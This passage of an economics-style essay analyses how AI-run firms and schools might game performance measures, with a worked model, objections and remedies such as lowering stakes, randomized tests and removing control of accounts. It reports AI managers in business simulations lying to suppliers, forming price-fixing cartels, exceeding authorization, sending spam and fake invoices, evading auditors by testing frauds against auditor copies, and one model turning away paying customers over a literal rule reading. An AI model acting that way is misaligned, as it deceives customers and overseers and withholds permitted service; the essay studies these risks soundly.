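|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | ×1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| ×2 | ×2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ×1 | ×2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ×2 | ×3 | 7 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.33 |
| ×2 | ×4 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When improvement ability doubles and gaming ability triples, true value at the old stakes stays the same, but the measure more than doubles. A district that also lowers the stakes to 1.8 ends up better off than before. In general, if improvement ability grows by a factor i and gaming ability by a factor k, the best achievable true value is multiplied by i²/k, so it falls only if k is greater than i². The fifth step therefore depends partly on whether anyone can lower the stakes.

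However, an AI that helps equally with both activities can still do harm if it works by reducing the effort they take. Suppose any given amount of improvement or gaming now takes a quarter of the effort. The school then behaves as if the stakes had quadrupled. At b = 4 it chooses 4 points of improvement and 4 of gaming, as it previously would have at b = 16, and true value falls from 1 to 0. Gaming has grown fourfold and improvement only twofold, because improvement gets harder faster. The district can restore the old result by cutting the stakes to 1. So the fourth step could come true even if the AI has no special talent for gaming, in organizations where improvement gets harder faster than gaming does.

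### Whether gaming does grow faster

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the fullest case for the measurement part of the fourth step. It argues that the cost of automating a task is falling exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. If a report costs $100 to write and $50 to check, a firm that skips the check saves a third of its costs. If AI writes the report for $1 and checking still costs $50, skipping the check saves 98%.

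Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will find it profitable to use AI whose work nobody has verified, while other people bear much of the risk. They expect output that scores well on measurable proxies but isn't what people wanted. They also expect a shortage of qualified checkers, because firms will automate the junior jobs where people learn the trade.

Their paper is theoretical and assumes that verification depends on scarce human time, which isn't always true. The automatic monitors that corrected China's dust readings worked without an inspector present, and Catalini and colleagues describe AI as expanding what people can measure. Verification will probably still take a lot of human time for work like a ten-year research programme, because even experts can't tell quickly whether it is good.

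Wang and colleagues make an argument close to the fourth step about AI training. They argue that strong optimization pushes a model towards its evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less effort to reach there. The evidence from AI agents is more mixed, since gaming on SWE-Bench Pro rose and then fell, and the stronger models in SpecBench did more genuine work. No study has tracked improvement, gaming and auditing together as models became more capable, so the relative speeds in the table are still unknown.

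The information claim might be more defensible than the fifth step as a whole. If most firms ran on the same AI system, they might all game about equally well, and a ranking by reported profit could still put the best firm first. If firms used systems as different as those tested in Vending-Bench, the ranking would partly reflect which system each firm had bought.

### Objections to the argument

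One objection is that investors and regulators will have AI too, and could use it to audit every transaction instead of a sample. Jayaraman and Milbourn's results on expert auditors suggest that better auditing helps with human managers. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots.

Suppose two AI auditors each miss 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they share most of their training and fail mostly on the same frauds, together they might miss 8%. They would still catch 92% of the frauds of a manager who chose them at random, but a manager that is a strong optimizer can test its accounts against copies of the auditors and commit only frauds from that 8%. The auditors' average performance therefore doesn't reliably predict how much fraud gets through. An auditor is much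 harder to fool if it checks something the manager can't write, such as the bank's own records or a count of the stock in the warehouse.

A second objection is that AI managers may be more honest than people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authorization when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's honesty in Vending-Bench fits this result and is good evidence that a very capable manager can be honest.

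But honesty doesn't reliably carry over from one model to another. GPT-6 Sol, from the same company and generation as Astra, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 used deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. An owner who replaces an honest system with a cheaper one may therefore change the firm's ethics without meaning to.

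An AI manager may also lack the scruples and fear of exposure that restrain people, but it leaves much better evidence of lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it invented the number. No auditor can check a human executive's memory that way. This advantage would disappear if the written reasoning stopped reflecting the model's real reasons.

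An AI manager that never cheats could still run a business badly if its eagerness to please lets other people cheat it. In the second phase of Project Vend, a shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran with an AI manager, newer models and tools helped the manager find goods reliably and set profitable prices, which made the shop more successful. But the manager's eagerness to please still made it easy to exploit.

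Measures can also change, unlike the fixed reward models behind most overoptimization curves. A regulator that finds a trick can ban it, which helps most when the regulator is faster than the firms. If it revises its rules once a year and firms take six months to find a new trick, they game the rules for half the year. If an AI manager finds one in a week, they game the rules for 98% of the year. Repeated revision can also settle on a poor rule, as it did for the lender that kept re-fitting. A regulator would probably need AI to find tricks before firms do.

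The last objection is that customers and courts eventually see true quality. Sometimes they see it quickly. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent so much spam that one recipient started a public thread about it. But many frauds have no victim who notices, and most of the firms that had probably backdated options never corrected their accounts.

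Even if discovery is certain, it may come too late to deter anyone. If a trick earns $10,000 a month and discovery costs the firm $200,000, the trick pays whenever it stays hidden for more than 20 months. Reputation deters only firms that expect to last. Andon Labs' three models launched 15 businesses at once, and an AI manager that can start companies so easily could close one before complaints arrive and open another. Rules that make owners liable after a company closes would remove much of that advantage.

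### Lowering the stakes

In the model, a district should cut the stakes from 4 to 1 when its AI manager's gaming ability has doubled. This raises true value from 0 to 0.5, but improvement falls from 2 points to 1 and the measured gain falls from 4 points to 1.5. An official who made this correct decision would have to defend a fall of more than half in the published gain.

A government that runs all the schools could keep to a flatter rule. Competing investors would find that much harder, for the same reason that competing lenders can't do it. Frankel and Kartik cite related work by Bond and Goldstein on financial markets. In that work, a policymaker who watches market activity to decide whether to intervene can benefit from committing to underuse the information it reveals, though such a commitment is easier for a central bank than for a hedge fund.

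Owners can lower the stakes inside their own firms, for instance by not telling an AI manager that only its final bank balance counts. They give up some profit if the manager would have responded honestly to the extra pressure. Rivals that keep the stakes high may then report better results and attract investors.

### Putting more information behind each measure

An investor could look at customer complaints, staff turnover and product tests as well as profit. This makes each trick less useful if it raises only one of these numbers. But the returns diminish quickly. If the limit that Aouad and colleagues found for reward models also applies here, collecting ten times as much of the same data would help very little. A different kind of evidence, such as an unannounced inspection, might help much more.

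Most of the cost is verification, and competition discourages firms from paying for it when buyers can't see which firms do. A firm that checks its AI's work at $50 a report can't match the price of one that doesn't. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes independent certification, so that buyers and investors can favor the firms that check. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their unverified AI does, and they expect insurers to sell coverage for AI's mistakes. An insurer would have good reason to check carefully because its own money would be at stake.

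Certification creates a new measure with high stakes of its own. If firms choose and pay their certifiers, lenient certifiers will tend to win customers. A regulator could avoid this by assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fee.

### Changing or hiding the measure

Suppose an hour of real work adds 2 points to a school's score on each of ten possible tests, and an hour of gaming adds 5 points on one test and nothing on the others. If the school knows which test will count, it games that test. If an inspector picks one of the ten at random afterwards, an hour of gaming adds only half a point on average, so the school does real work.

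But this protection fails if AI improves gaming much more than real work. If AI makes gaming ten times as productive and real work only twice as productive, an hour of gaming is worth 5 points on average and an hour of real work 4, so the school goes back to gaming. The random draw also doesn't protect against tricks that work on every test, such as altering the database that stores the results.

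Frankel and Kartik cite several theoretical papers that support using such uncertainty under certain conditions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer found that randomized reward schemes can reduce gaming and improve effort, and Perez-Richet and Skreta found benefits from noisy tests when people can manipulate the result. But a hidden measure makes it harder for honest organizations to know what to improve. A hospital that loses funding under a secret rule can't easily appeal, so courts may not allow a regulator to use such a rule.

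Competition is less of an obstacle to keeping measures secret than to lowering the stakes. An investor who finds an informative measure that nobody else uses has good reason to keep it secret, since no firm is gaming it yet. The advantage shrinks as other investors copy the measure and firms start to respond to it. A capable AI manager might also work out a hidden rule by comparing the firms that won funding with those that didn't.

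### Removing opportunity

The clearest successes in reducing gaming by people came from taking control of the measure away from those who gained by changing it, as when teachers from other schools began marking New York's exams. The equivalent for an AI-run firm would be to give the managing system no control over the accounts, the customer surveys or the choice of auditor. The firm's bank could report its revenue directly, and the system that runs the warehouse shouldn't also count the stock.

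Blocking one route can lead an agent to a worse one. Qwen 3.8 began sending invoices to strangers only after email providers had blocked its messages. It would be sensible to expect this kind of substitution from a stronger optimizer and to close several routes at once.

Andon Labs' 15 businesses ran under stricter rules than Bottleneck Labs' seven agents. They could not approach strangers, had to make refunds easy and had to deliver within 24 hours. Faisal's report of the trial mentions no fake invoices or spam, although Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. The models were also newer, so the rules may not fully explain the better behavior. The rules also had a drawback, because GPT-6.2 Astra read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

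A firm that restricts its own AI may lose business to rivals that don't, so competition undermines voluntary restrictions. Competition has much less effect on restrictions that apply to every firm in a market. A bank or payment company can impose such restrictions if all the competing firms depend on it, but if it has rivals of its own, some customers may leave for a less strict one. A law requiring all payment companies to impose the restrictions avoids that problem.
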